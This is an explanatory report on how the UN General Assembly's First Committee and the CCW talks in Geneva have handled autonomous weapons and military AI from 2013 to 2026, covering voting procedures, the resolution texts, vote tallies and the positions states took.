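# The UN General Assembly First Committee as a forum for autonomous weapons and military AI

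## How the First Committee makes decisions

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human action. Governments discuss rules for these weapons in two forums. In Geneva, the 128 parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) act by consensus, so one state can block a decision. The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which meets in New York, decides by majority vote and can adopt a resolution even if a minority of states objects.

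UN documents usually use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The Assembly's 2025 resolution on the subject does not define them, and its sponsors put "lethal" in the title but mostly left it out of the text. Iran gave the unclear definition and scope as one reason for abstaining, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the debate. China also abstained and made much the same complaint.

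### Members, agenda and calendar

The General Assembly divides most of its agenda among six Main Committees. The First Committee handles disarmament and international security, and the other five deal with economic, social, decolonisation, budgetary and legal questions. All 193 members of the Assembly sit on each committee. Under the United Nations' *Rules of procedure*, every member has one vote. The Chair does not vote, but another member of the Chair's delegation may.

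Each September, the plenary (the full General Assembly) assigns agenda items to its committees, which may not add their own. In 2025 it assigned the First Committee 19 items, according to the United Nations' *Report of the First Committee* (2025), and the committee worked through them in three phases. It held a general debate from 8 to 17 October, followed by thematic discussions until 28 October. These discussions were grouped by subject into "clusters", such as outer space (cluster 3) and conventional weapons (cluster 4), which includes autonomous weapons. The committee then took action on draft proposals from 30 October to 6 November. The timetable for 2026 was similar, with a deadline for drafts at noon on 15 October.

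### One draft, from tabling to resolution

On 14 October 2025, Austria and 20 other states submitted a draft resolution titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Its number is A/C.1/80/L.41, which delegates shorten to "L.41". The number identifies the General Assembly (A), its First Committee (C.1), the 80th session (80) and limited distribution (L), the class the UN uses for drafts.

Any member may submit a draft, and others may co-sponsor it until shortly before the vote. Trinidad and Tobago joined L.41 from the floor a few minutes before voting began. Sponsorship brings few formal rights. A sponsor may withdraw its text before voting starts if nobody has amended it, but may not explain its vote on its own proposal. A long list of sponsors is politically valuable because it shows undecided governments how broad the support already is.

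The committee generally votes only on texts that delegations received by the day before, but the Chair can allow later changes. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025) records that on 6 November the committee's Secretary read out what she called corrections to L.41. One removed international criminal law from the list of legal fields that apply to autonomous weapons. Another replaced a phrase about global security and regional stability with the standard UN formula, "international peace and security". At least the first changed the substance of the text. India later thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns, but did not say what those concerns were.

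The Chair had planned to take L.41 on 4 November with the rest of the conventional weapons cluster but postponed it, and it became the last draft the committee took up that session. The United States had not expected the delay, and on 4 November its delegate explained its vote against L.41 even though the committee had not yet voted on it.

Before voting on L.41 as a whole, the committee voted separately on 11 of its paragraphs. Any representative may request such votes. If someone objects, the committee first votes on whether to divide the text. If the committee rejects every operative paragraph, the whole draft is also rejected. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists the United States, Iran and Russia as the states that requested the votes on L.41. The committee kept all 11 paragraphs. The weakest results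 were 135-5-13 (yes, no, abstention) for the operative paragraph that looks ahead to negotiations, and 135-3-14 for a preambular paragraph noting the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty.

Paragraph votes let a state support a resolution while recording its objection to one paragraph. India voted for L.41 as a whole but abstained on the paragraph that mentions human rights law, which it considers outside the committee's subject. Sponsors can also see from these votes which paragraph is losing them support. But paragraph votes take time. On 4 November, the Chair warned that voting on the conventional weapons cluster would take at least an hour and had to start before noon to finish by one, because nobody may interrupt a vote once it has begun except on a point of order about the voting itself.

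States may explain their votes before or after the vote is taken. Russia spoke before the vote on L.41 and urged others to join it in voting no. China, Israel and India spoke afterwards. These statements matter because a yes vote can come with conditions. India, for example, voted yes but said that the CCW was the right forum for the issue.

The committee adopted L.41 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, but this was only a recommendation. Under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure* for plenary meetings, the Assembly normally waits for a committee's report before it takes a final decision. The First Committee's report, A/80/534 of 13 November, listed L.41 as draft resolution 46 of 60. The plenary can move quickly because it reopens the discussion only if a third of the members present and voting want it to. On 1 December it acted on all of the committee's texts, more than 60, and adopted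 L.41 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The text is now resolution 80/57 and is listed under that number in the United Nations' record of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

### Counting the votes

Both bodies decide by a majority of members "present and voting", and members who abstain count as not voting. The calculations for L.41 follow.

| | Committee, 6 November 2025 | Plenary, 1 December 2025 |
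|---|---|---|
| Yes | 156 | 164 |
| No | 5 | 6 |
| Abstentions | 8 | 7 |
| Votes that count (yes and no) | 161 | 170 |
| Needed for a simple majority | 81 | 86 |
| Needed for two thirds | rule does not apply | 114 |
| Members taking no part | 24 | 16 |

The totals differ because states are not required to attend, and eight more took part in the plenary vote than in the committee vote. The rise from 156 to 164 votes in favour is therefore weak evidence that any state changed its position between the two votes. Attendance also varies within a single meeting. On L.41, 153 delegations registered a position on the paragraph about negotiations, and 169 did so on the whole text a few minutes later.

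Neither the First Committee nor the General Assembly plenary can take a decision unless a majority of members, 97 of 193, is present. A tied vote in the committee defeats a proposal. In plenary, a tie leads to a second vote within 48 hours, and a second tie defeats the proposal.

The two-thirds rule comes from Article 18 of the UN Charter and applies only in plenary, to "important questions". The Charter's list of these includes the admission of new members, budgetary questions and "recommendations with respect to the maintenance of international peace and security". The list does not mention disarmament, so one could argue over whether a resolution on a single class of weapon falls under the last heading. This made no practical difference for resolution 80/57, which received 50 more votes than a two-thirds majority required. Where the rule applies, it also covers amendments and paragraphs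 voted on separately. The Assembly can add categories to the list by a simple majority.

Abstentions matter more on divisive texts. On the same day in December, the plenary adopted a resolution on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Abstentions don't count towards the total, so a two-thirds majority was 85 of 127 votes, and the text passed easily. If the threshold were two thirds of the whole membership, it would have needed 129 votes and failed. A government that dislikes a draft therefore makes it easier to pass by abstaining than by voting no.

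### When a text costs money

Under rule 153, a committee may not recommend a draft resolution that involves spending, such as on interpreters, translators or travel for experts, without a cost estimate from the Secretary-General. The plenary may not vote on the draft until the Fifth Committee, which handles the budget, has had the chance to report on its budgetary effect.

The committee's 2025 draft on transparency in armaments is an example of this procedure. Its sponsors wanted a group of governmental experts to meet for three separate weeks in 2027 and 2028 to review the UN's register of arms transfers. Before the vote, the Secretary read out each office's cost estimate, covering interpretation, translation, consultants, sound technicians and travel for up to 20 experts. The items add up to about $325,000 for 2027 and $547,000 for 2028. The draft passed by 149 votes to none, with 25 abstentions.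 The United States did not object to the estimate but said the UN should put no extra resources into the work.

The budget review can delay a resolution that already has the votes. In December 2022 the Assembly's president postponed action on a draft about an arms race in outer space so that the Fifth Committee could review its costs, according to a UN release reproduced in *United Nations General Assembly Adopts Draft Resolutions Regarding Space Weapons* (Cowing, 2022). L.41 avoided this review. Its sponsors asked for no meeting or report in 2025, and the Secretary read out no cost estimate for it. A future resolution that set up a negotiation would need an estimate, at a time when several large contributors are pressing the UN to spend less.

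### What a resolution can do

General Assembly resolutions are recommendations and do not bind states to change their conduct, even when the wording is strong. In the nuclear command resolution, the Assembly "demanded" that human control be maintained, but this created no new obligation for the nine states that voted no.

The Assembly has much more concrete power over the UN's own work. It can request a report from the Secretary-General, as it did on autonomous weapons in 2023, or convene consultations, as it did on autonomous weapons for 2025. It can set up a working group open to all members, like the one on the security of information and communications technology that ran from 2021 to 2025. It can also call a conference to negotiate a treaty, which binds only the states that choose to join it.

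L.41 shows the difference between the Assembly's recommendations and its decisions. It has four operative paragraphs. In the first three the Assembly "underlines", "stresses" and "calls upon", and the third is addressed to the parties to the CCW, who may ignore it. Only the fourth begins with "decides", and it puts autonomous weapons on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session. The First Committee cannot add items to its own agenda, so this paragraph made it easier for the sponsors to bring the subject back in 2026. Russia read the paragraph this way and voted against it, arguing that discussion in New York would put pressure on the Geneva talks.

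### The same texts every year

Many of the committee's draft resolutions return each year with few changes. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, has monitored the committee since 2002. Its *UN General Assembly First Committee* describes the committee as a "resolution-generating machine" that votes on redundant texts year after year, with delegates bound to positions their capitals settled long ago.

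In 2025 France and Germany proposed, among other savings, that states concentrate on drafts that create new mandates or make substantial updates. Russia answered that a text's sponsor should decide how often to bring it back. The Netherlands takes a middle course by bringing the transparency draft only every third year.

Part of the case for annual texts comes from Reaching Critical Will itself, which says that resolutions can help to set norms without being binding and that the votes show where governments stand. A yearly vote on similar wording also shows whether a government has changed its position, which a single vote cannot do. Annual texts also suited autonomous weapons because the Geneva talks were working towards a 2026 deadline, which a three-year gap would have missed. Still, L.41 was a borderline case under the French and German test. It created no new mandate, and its claim to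 be a substantial update rested mostly on one paragraph about future negotiations.

### Losing agreement

The committee can adopt a text without a vote. If nobody asks for one, the Chair says that the sponsors would like the text adopted without a vote, and declares it adopted if nobody objects. In 2012 the committee adopted 30 of its 59 texts this way, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, Concluding Session, Sends 59 Draft Texts to General Assembly*. In 2025 it adopted 14 of 63 this way. That year Indonesia's delegate complained that consensus was becoming "a luxury in this Committee".

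The First Committee can adopt a resolution without a vote even when states disagree with parts of it. Colombia, Japan and South Africa sponsor a resolution on the illicit trade in small arms every year, and from 2022 to 2025 it passed without a vote. In 2025, however, the committee voted separately on three paragraphs, one of which drew 23 abstentions and a vote against, before adopting the whole resolution without objection. The United States did not block adoption but dissociated itself from the language on the Arms Trade Treaty, which it has not joined.

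On 29 October 2026, the First Committee adopted the draft resolution on the illicit trade in small arms by a recorded vote of 178 to 1, with no abstentions. The United States cast the only vote against, according to *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 that took its figures from the UN's record of the meeting, GA/DIS/3781. The record does not include a reason for the American vote. The number of co-sponsors had already fallen from 87 in 2022 to 76.

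The sponsors can no longer present their resolution as the agreed view of every UN member. Reaching Critical Will points out that texts adopted by consensus mark the subjects on which states may be ready to negotiate. But the sponsors kept the resolution and its schedule of meetings up to 2030. At the same meeting, the committee approved the new draft on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it. All except North Korea are parties to the CCW, where any one of those four could have blocked the draft by objecting.

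## The Geneva talks and why Austria took the issue to New York

### A convention run by consensus

The CCW covers weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention is a framework that bans no weapon itself. The rules are in five protocols, on subjects such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. A treaty on autonomous weapons under the CCW would be the sixth protocol. The parties adopted the most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Magnus Løvold, who reported on the 2026 talks from Geneva, writes a newsletter for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

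The parties meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference about every five years. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) notes that the first such conference recommended this interval. At these meetings, the parties agree on the mandates of expert groups, which set out what a group may do, by when and under which rules.

Procedural decisions also require consensus. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW has gradually turned "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". A government can hold up a whole CCW meeting over a side issue, whereas many other multilateral bodies can settle a dispute over the agenda by a vote.

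### From "questions" to "an instrument"

The talks began with a decision in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The Fifth Review Conference then created a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties, which first met in November 2017. Russia thought a formal group was premature but did not block it. In 2018, most parties wanted the group to meet for ten days the following year, but Russia would accept only seven.

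In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, under which international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies fully to autonomous weapons and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles are not legally binding and do not specify how much control a human operator must have. The parties also asked the group to work on "aspects of the normative and operational framework", a phrase vague enough to cover both a treaty and a voluntary code.

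Treaty supporters made their first big push at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. The United States wanted a non-binding code of conduct instead, and Russia and India also opposed treaty negotiations. The conference settled on asking the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). When the group first met under this mandate, in March 2022, Russia held up the agenda and delegations spent part of the week in informal talks.

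The 2022 annual meeting changed little. It asked the group to "intensify" its consideration of proposals, according to a later United Nations document. The 2023 meeting went further and asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The last four words let governments that wanted a treaty and governments that wanted guidelines agree to the same sentence. The speaker in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing on the group's work by the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, called the wording "a carefully crafted formula". Delegates drafted it in private, and Reaching Critical Will complained that they had kept civil society out of the discussions on the mandate.

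| Decision | What the parties agreed that experts should do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" |
| 2019 | work on "aspects of the normative and operational framework" |
| 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2022 | "intensify the consideration of proposals" and elaborate measures |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
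| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The parties have never agreed to "negotiate", but over 13 years the work they have agreed to do has become more definite, moving from questions to measures and then to an instrument.

### Austria's case for New York

Austria first raised the matter in the First Committee in October 2022, when it delivered a joint statement for 70 states. They said that autonomous weapons raised serious humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns and that the world needed internationally agreed rules and limits. The statement showed that a large group of states from several regions would support a common position, though it did not commit them to a new forum. The Geneva talks had no way to record such support.

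A year later, on 5 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), jointly called on states to conclude a treaty with clear prohibitions and restrictions by the end of 2026. Delegates were still citing the deadline two years later, according to the *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Austria and its partners tabled their first draft resolution later in October 2023, and the committee adopted it on 1 November.

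Their most practical reason was that the Geneva talks ran by consensus, so any one state could block a decision. By then Russia had used the consensus rule to cut meeting time and hold up an agenda, and the 2021 Review Conference had ended without a negotiating mandate although many parties wanted one. In the First Committee, which can adopt resolutions by majority vote, a draft facing the same objections would lose a few votes but could still pass.

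Another reason was that at least 65 UN members are outside the CCW, among them Egypt, Iran and North Korea. So are several Caribbean states, although the Caribbean Community had adopted its own declaration in favour of a treaty in September 2023. States outside the CCW can attend the Geneva talks as observers. The group's chair held an online consultation for observers in January 2026, which Acheson (2026) reported on for Reaching Critical Will in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. But observers have no part in the decision in Geneva, whereas they can vote in New York.

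The sponsors also argued that autonomous weapons raise issues beyond the scope of the CCW. The convention is part of humanitarian law and deals with the use of weapons in armed conflict. It is less suited to addressing the risks that armed groups or criminals acquire cheap autonomous weapons, that rival states start an arms race, or that two automated forces escalate a crisis before anyone can intervene. It also does not settle whether a machine should ever decide to kill a person, even lawfully. The 2023 resolution therefore asked the Secretary-General to collect views on security, technology and ethics as well as law.

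This last argument is weaker than the other two, because the Geneva talks can address ethics more easily than proliferation or policing. The CCW's preamble appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, and in 1995 its parties banned blinding laser weapons partly because governments found them abhorrent.

### The objections

India voted against the 2023 resolution, objecting mainly that it would duplicate the work of the CCW, whose expert group already included the right diplomats and military lawyers. The United States voted in favour that year but warned against a parallel process. The sponsors responded by writing support for the Geneva group into their text and keeping their requests small. The Assembly's later consultations took two days in May 2025, while the Geneva group met for ten days that year, so the duplication was minor. It would become serious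 if the Assembly opened negotiations while the CCW was still drafting.

Russia objected that action in New York would weaken the CCW. If governments can take a dispute to a body that votes, they have less reason to compromise in one that doesn't. The record since 2023 gives this only limited support. Two weeks after the First Committee's first vote, the CCW parties agreed on the first mandate to mention an "instrument". The vote did not prevent that agreement, though the timing does not prove that it helped. Austria also kept working in Geneva, and in October 2026 it took its proposal for treaty negotiations to the CCW.

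The convention's own members have done much of the damage to it. Reaching Critical Will reported that the 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and that delegations skipped the general debate. In November 2026, two meetings on existing protocols ended without adopting an agenda because Russia would not agree to the arrangements for observers.

The strongest objection to negotiating a treaty outside the CCW is that the military powers can stay out of it. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all CCW parties, and all have the means to develop autonomous weapons. Israel has long argued that the CCW strikes the right balance between military necessity and humanitarian concerns. Without these states, a treaty written elsewhere will bind mostly governments that never planned to field such weapons.

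Supporters of the New York route reply that a treaty can influence states outside it by shaping what their allies, arms manufacturers and publics regard as acceptable. Earlier treaties have a mixed record of doing this. A CCW protocol also binds only the states that accept it, so Washington and Moscow could refuse to join one just as they could refuse to join a treaty made elsewhere. Working by consensus lets them shape the text without committing them to accept it. They are more likely to follow a text they helped to write, but consensus also gives them a veto over everyone else's rules.

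### The rolling text

Under the 2023 mandate, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round of talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, describes an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A phrase limiting the elements to the CCW's scope was in square brackets, which in diplomatic drafts usually means that states have not agreed on the wording. Even the provisional agreements came with the reservation that nothing had reached consensus until everything had.

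A cross-regional group of states had already called the draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations" in a joint statement described in Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*. Just over 40 states held this view at the start of the March 2026 session. By the end of the week more than 70 did, after a group of African states joined, according to WILPF, which runs Reaching Critical Will.

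Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 of the 128 CCW parties among the supporters in August, just over half. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, cites a count of about 130 countries worldwide that support a new treaty in principle. Supporting a treaty in principle is a weaker commitment than being ready to negotiate now, on this text and in this forum.

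The group finished on the night of Friday 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on that date. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreement on 5 September, before the text was published.

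Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) welcomed an agreement on the basic elements for defining autonomous weapons and their use. However, the text lost some of its substance in the final session. According to Løvold, American and Russian delegates pushed to delete or dilute provisions that had wide support. Someone familiar with the talks told the *Washington Post* that it was "death by a thousand paper cuts". Still, both countries had joined a consensus on elements of an instrument, which gave the Review Conference a basis for further work.

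### Two timetables for a treaty

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the Review Conference open negotiations on a sixth protocol. An expert group open to all parties would meet in Geneva for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and submit a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. The seven countries wanted the negotiators to build on the elements agreed in September, and did not propose any specific prohibitions.

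On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the conference committee handling the subject, circulated a draft mandate of his own. It kept the goal of a protocol but gave negotiators 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, which was five more days in all and an extra year. Schialer may have hoped that reluctant governments would find a slower schedule easier to accept, but it did not address their main complaint. As Løvold reported, the United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol.

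Others wanted a tighter mandate. Egypt, which has signed but not ratified the CCW, called in the First Committee for a fixed timeframe. Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year deadline and urged states to reject a mandate for anything less than a protocol. Belgium warned in the First Committee that failure would badly damage confidence in the CCW.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute over observers' speaking rights. The European Union has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. The week before, Russia had demanded that observers speak only in a single slot at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". If any party complained of a breach, the whole slot would end. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers said.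 Løvold reported that the United States, which sides with Russia on the treaty question, also objected to the conditions.

Russia then blocked the agenda. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) also reported this from the opening day and attributed it to a dispute over observer rights. In an interview for *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, said the cause was the EU's speaking rights. He added that the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure and that delegates met informally all week. That fits reports of closed-door drafting later in the week.

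Early on, a clear majority backed the plan to negotiate a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework.

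During the night, the supporters of a treaty agreed to replace the protocol with an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with a presumption that it would be a protocol. They then gave up that presumption. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Both phrases were gone by half past three. On Saturday 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028.

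The majority had reason to accept so little, because the expert group's mandate ran out in 2026 and without a decision the Geneva talks would have had no mandate.

In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate" in the same report. Press coverage was also split. The agency report in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) led with the path to an agreement, while ABC's said that efforts to set firm rules had stalled. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

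Nakamitsu has a point about the wording. For the first time, the CCW parties have agreed to produce an instrument on autonomous weapons, with an end date. Earlier mandates referred to measures or elements. The word "instrument" does not rule out a treaty. In 2002 the parties gave a working group a mandate on explosive remnants of war that used the same word, and a year later adopted a binding protocol.

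But the 2002 mandate was to "negotiate", the word Russia refused to accept in 2026. The campaigners' reading is more likely to prove correct, because the new mandate leaves the instrument's legal status open, and the United States and Russia, which both oppose binding rules, can each block a protocol in 2028 as easily as they could in 2026.

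## What the resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI have done

Austria and its partners have brought four texts on autonomous weapons to the First Committee since 2023, and the committee has adopted each by a wide margin. None of them orders treaty negotiations. In the first two, the Assembly gave the UN Secretary-General and his staff a task. In 2025 and 2026, the sponsors addressed their main demand to the parties to the CCW instead.

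| Text | Main request | Committee vote | Plenary vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | Secretary-General to report on states' views | 164-5-8 | 152-4-11 |
| 79/62 (2024) | open consultations in New York in 2025 | 161-3-13 | 166-3-15 |
| 80/57 (2025) | CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument | 156-5-8 | 164-6-7 |
| L.37 (2026) | CCW parties to advance to negotiations | 163-5-9 | no result known as of 5 December 2026 |

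It is unclear whether the plenary has voted on the 2026 text. The plenary adopted the three earlier texts on 22 December 2023, 2 December 2024 and 1 December 2025.

### A report, then two days of talks

In resolution 78/241 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons and report within a year. It also asked him to invite comments from international organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry and put them in an annex, according to *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

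The resulting report, United Nations document A/79/88 of 1 July 2024, summarises what states wrote about definitions, risks, possible benefits, existing talks and next steps. It does so "without prejudice to their individual positions", so it committed no government to anything. António Guterres repeated his call for a treaty by 2026 in his own conclusions. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reviewed the same replies in its *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024).

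Support for the 2023 text fell from 164 votes in committee to 152 in plenary, mostly because ten fewer states took part in the plenary vote, which came three days before Christmas.

In resolution 79/62 of 2024, the General Assembly called for informal talks in New York among governments and non-governmental organisations on the dangers of autonomous weapons and possible ways to control them (Klare, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, 2024). Stop Killer Robots welcomed the talks as the first of their kind in New York to include all states (*161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024).

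The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Delegations from 96 states, about half the UN's membership, attended, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Russia's delegate criticised the consultations in the First Committee that November, saying that a limited number of states had repeated well-known positions, according to an automatic transcript, United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). "Limited" is a harsh description of 96 states, since the CCW has only 128 parties. But the consultations were informal and could not make decisions, and many of the states that had voted to hold them did not attend.

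### From "future negotiations" to "negotiations"

The sponsors of resolution 80/57 did not ask for a second round of talks. The resolution only "encourages States to conduct further exchanges", without saying where or when, an omission that Stop Killer Robots criticised. Its new element was a call for the CCW parties to work towards completing the set of elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It also notes the Secretary-General's calls for a binding treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others and, in the same sentence, his remark that the work in Geneva was moving in the right direction.

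The text contains concessions to governments that want to use the technology, such as a paragraph recognising that emerging technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances.

Paragraph votes show which parts of the text were divisive. Reaching Critical Will lists the results for the plenary as well as the committee:

- No state voted against the paragraph affirming that international law, including human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons (147-0-9).
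- The paragraph warning of an arms race, escalation and proliferation had no votes against it either (149-0-8).
- The call on the CCW parties passed by 138-5-14, and the paragraph on the Secretary-General's treaty calls by 140-3-14.
- A paragraph recalling the Assembly's own report and consultations drew the most abstentions (141-1-15).

No government asked for a separate vote on the paragraph that says weapons must not be used if they cannot comply with humanitarian law, or on the paragraphs about the role of humans in the use of force and addressing the problem within the CCW. Governments disagreed mostly about whether to negotiate a treaty and what part the Assembly should play, and much less about whether existing law applies.

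The 2026 draft, A/C.1/81/L.37, was more direct than the previous year's wording, which had treated negotiations as something that might follow once the elements were complete. Løvold quotes the draft's request that the convention's parties "advance to negotiations on an instrument" for these weapons. The Geneva group had adopted its report on the elements by October 2026, so the sponsors had good reason to ask for negotiations.

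The sponsors lost almost no support by strengthening the wording, though sponsors usually fear losing votes when they do this. Compared with the 2025 committee vote, seven more states voted yes, one more abstained, and the number voting against stayed at five. Eight more states took part, so better attendance may explain some of the extra yes votes.

### Who votes against, and why

Russia has voted against all four texts. In 2023, according to the United Nations record of the meeting, it also announced votes against four individual paragraphs. It mainly argues that action in New York undermines the talks in Geneva, but it also disagrees on substance. In the 2025 debate on military AI, its delegate said that exaggerating the risks was unacceptable and that AI in weapons systems could reduce errors and miscalculation.

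The states voting with Russia have changed. They were Belarus, India, Mali and Niger in 2023, and Belarus and North Korea in 2024. In 2026 they were Belarus, North Korea, Israel and the United States.

The most important change is that of the United States, which supported the 2023 text and did not oppose the one in 2024, but voted against those in 2025 and 2026. It also supported a separate resolution on military AI in 2024 and opposed it in 2025. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American explanation, a warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The article links this to President Donald Trump's description of AI as a race that the United States must win.

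The US government changed between the two votes, but the military AI text changed little. The only major addition was a three-day meeting with no decision-making power, which is far from centralised control. The United States has also voted against texts unrelated to AI, such as the 2026 resolution on small arms, so its votes on autonomous weapons probably reflect a broader objection to UN processes as well as a view about these weapons.

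India moved the other way, from voting no in 2023 to voting yes in 2025, though it still insists that the CCW is the right forum. China and Iran abstained in 2025, and both complained that definitions were unclear. Such an abstention leaves a government free to join later talks without having endorsed their direction.

A state can vote for a resolution without supporting a treaty now. In September 2025, 42 states told the Geneva group that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Two months later, 156 states voted for the resolution in committee. The gap is partly due to many UN members being outside the CCW. But the sponsors also won broad support by asking for little, and Stop Killer Robots called the 2025 text a "modest approach" that did not reflect what most states wanted.

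The campaign names 31 sponsors for 2025, including the State of Palestine. Belgium is the only NATO member among them, and none has nuclear weapons. The governments that have invested most in military technology may vote for the text, but they have not sponsored it.

### A separate track for military AI

Autonomous weapons are one part of military AI, which also includes software that sorts intelligence, suggests targets or helps commanders plan. The Netherlands and South Korea lead the work on this wider subject in the First Committee. They hosted the first two international summits on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, and brought a draft resolution to the committee soon after the second.

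Military AI falls to the First Committee partly because the Assembly has kept it out of its other work on AI. The scientific panel and the annual global dialogue on AI that the Assembly set up in August 2025 cover only non-military uses. So does a draft that the Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved on 25 November 2026. The draft passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The First Committee's texts on military AI have had about twice as many votes in favour, even though military AI is usually thought the more sensitive subject.

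The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, on 24 December 2024, after the First Committee had approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to gather states' views, as it had on autonomous weapons a year earlier, and his report appeared in 2025. The draft left autonomous weapons mainly to the Geneva group, so its sponsors were not competing with those of the autonomous weapons resolution.

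The second resolution, 80/58, added three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. The Dutch delegate described a "step by step approach" and said that the sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint". This caution helped attract 63 co-sponsors, twice as many as the autonomous weapons text had. The committee adopted the draft by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

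The United Nations transcript shows how different the objections were:

- Russia said that the text promoted an exclusively Western approach. In its view "responsible use" is a concept unknown to humanitarian law, and it brings in criteria, such as trustworthiness, on which states have not agreed.
- Iran considered it premature to say that international law fully applies to AI. It also feared that talk of responsible use would help a few countries to keep the technology to themselves, and said it would abstain.
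- Belarus, which also said it would abstain, complained that the text did not define its key terms and preferred to use existing bodies, including the Geneva group on autonomous weapons.

Russia and the United States therefore took the same side for nearly opposite reasons. Russia saw an attempt to spread Western rules, while the United States saw the beginnings of global control over an industry that American companies lead. It is hard for the sponsors to win both back, because a change that satisfied one might well confirm the other's fears.

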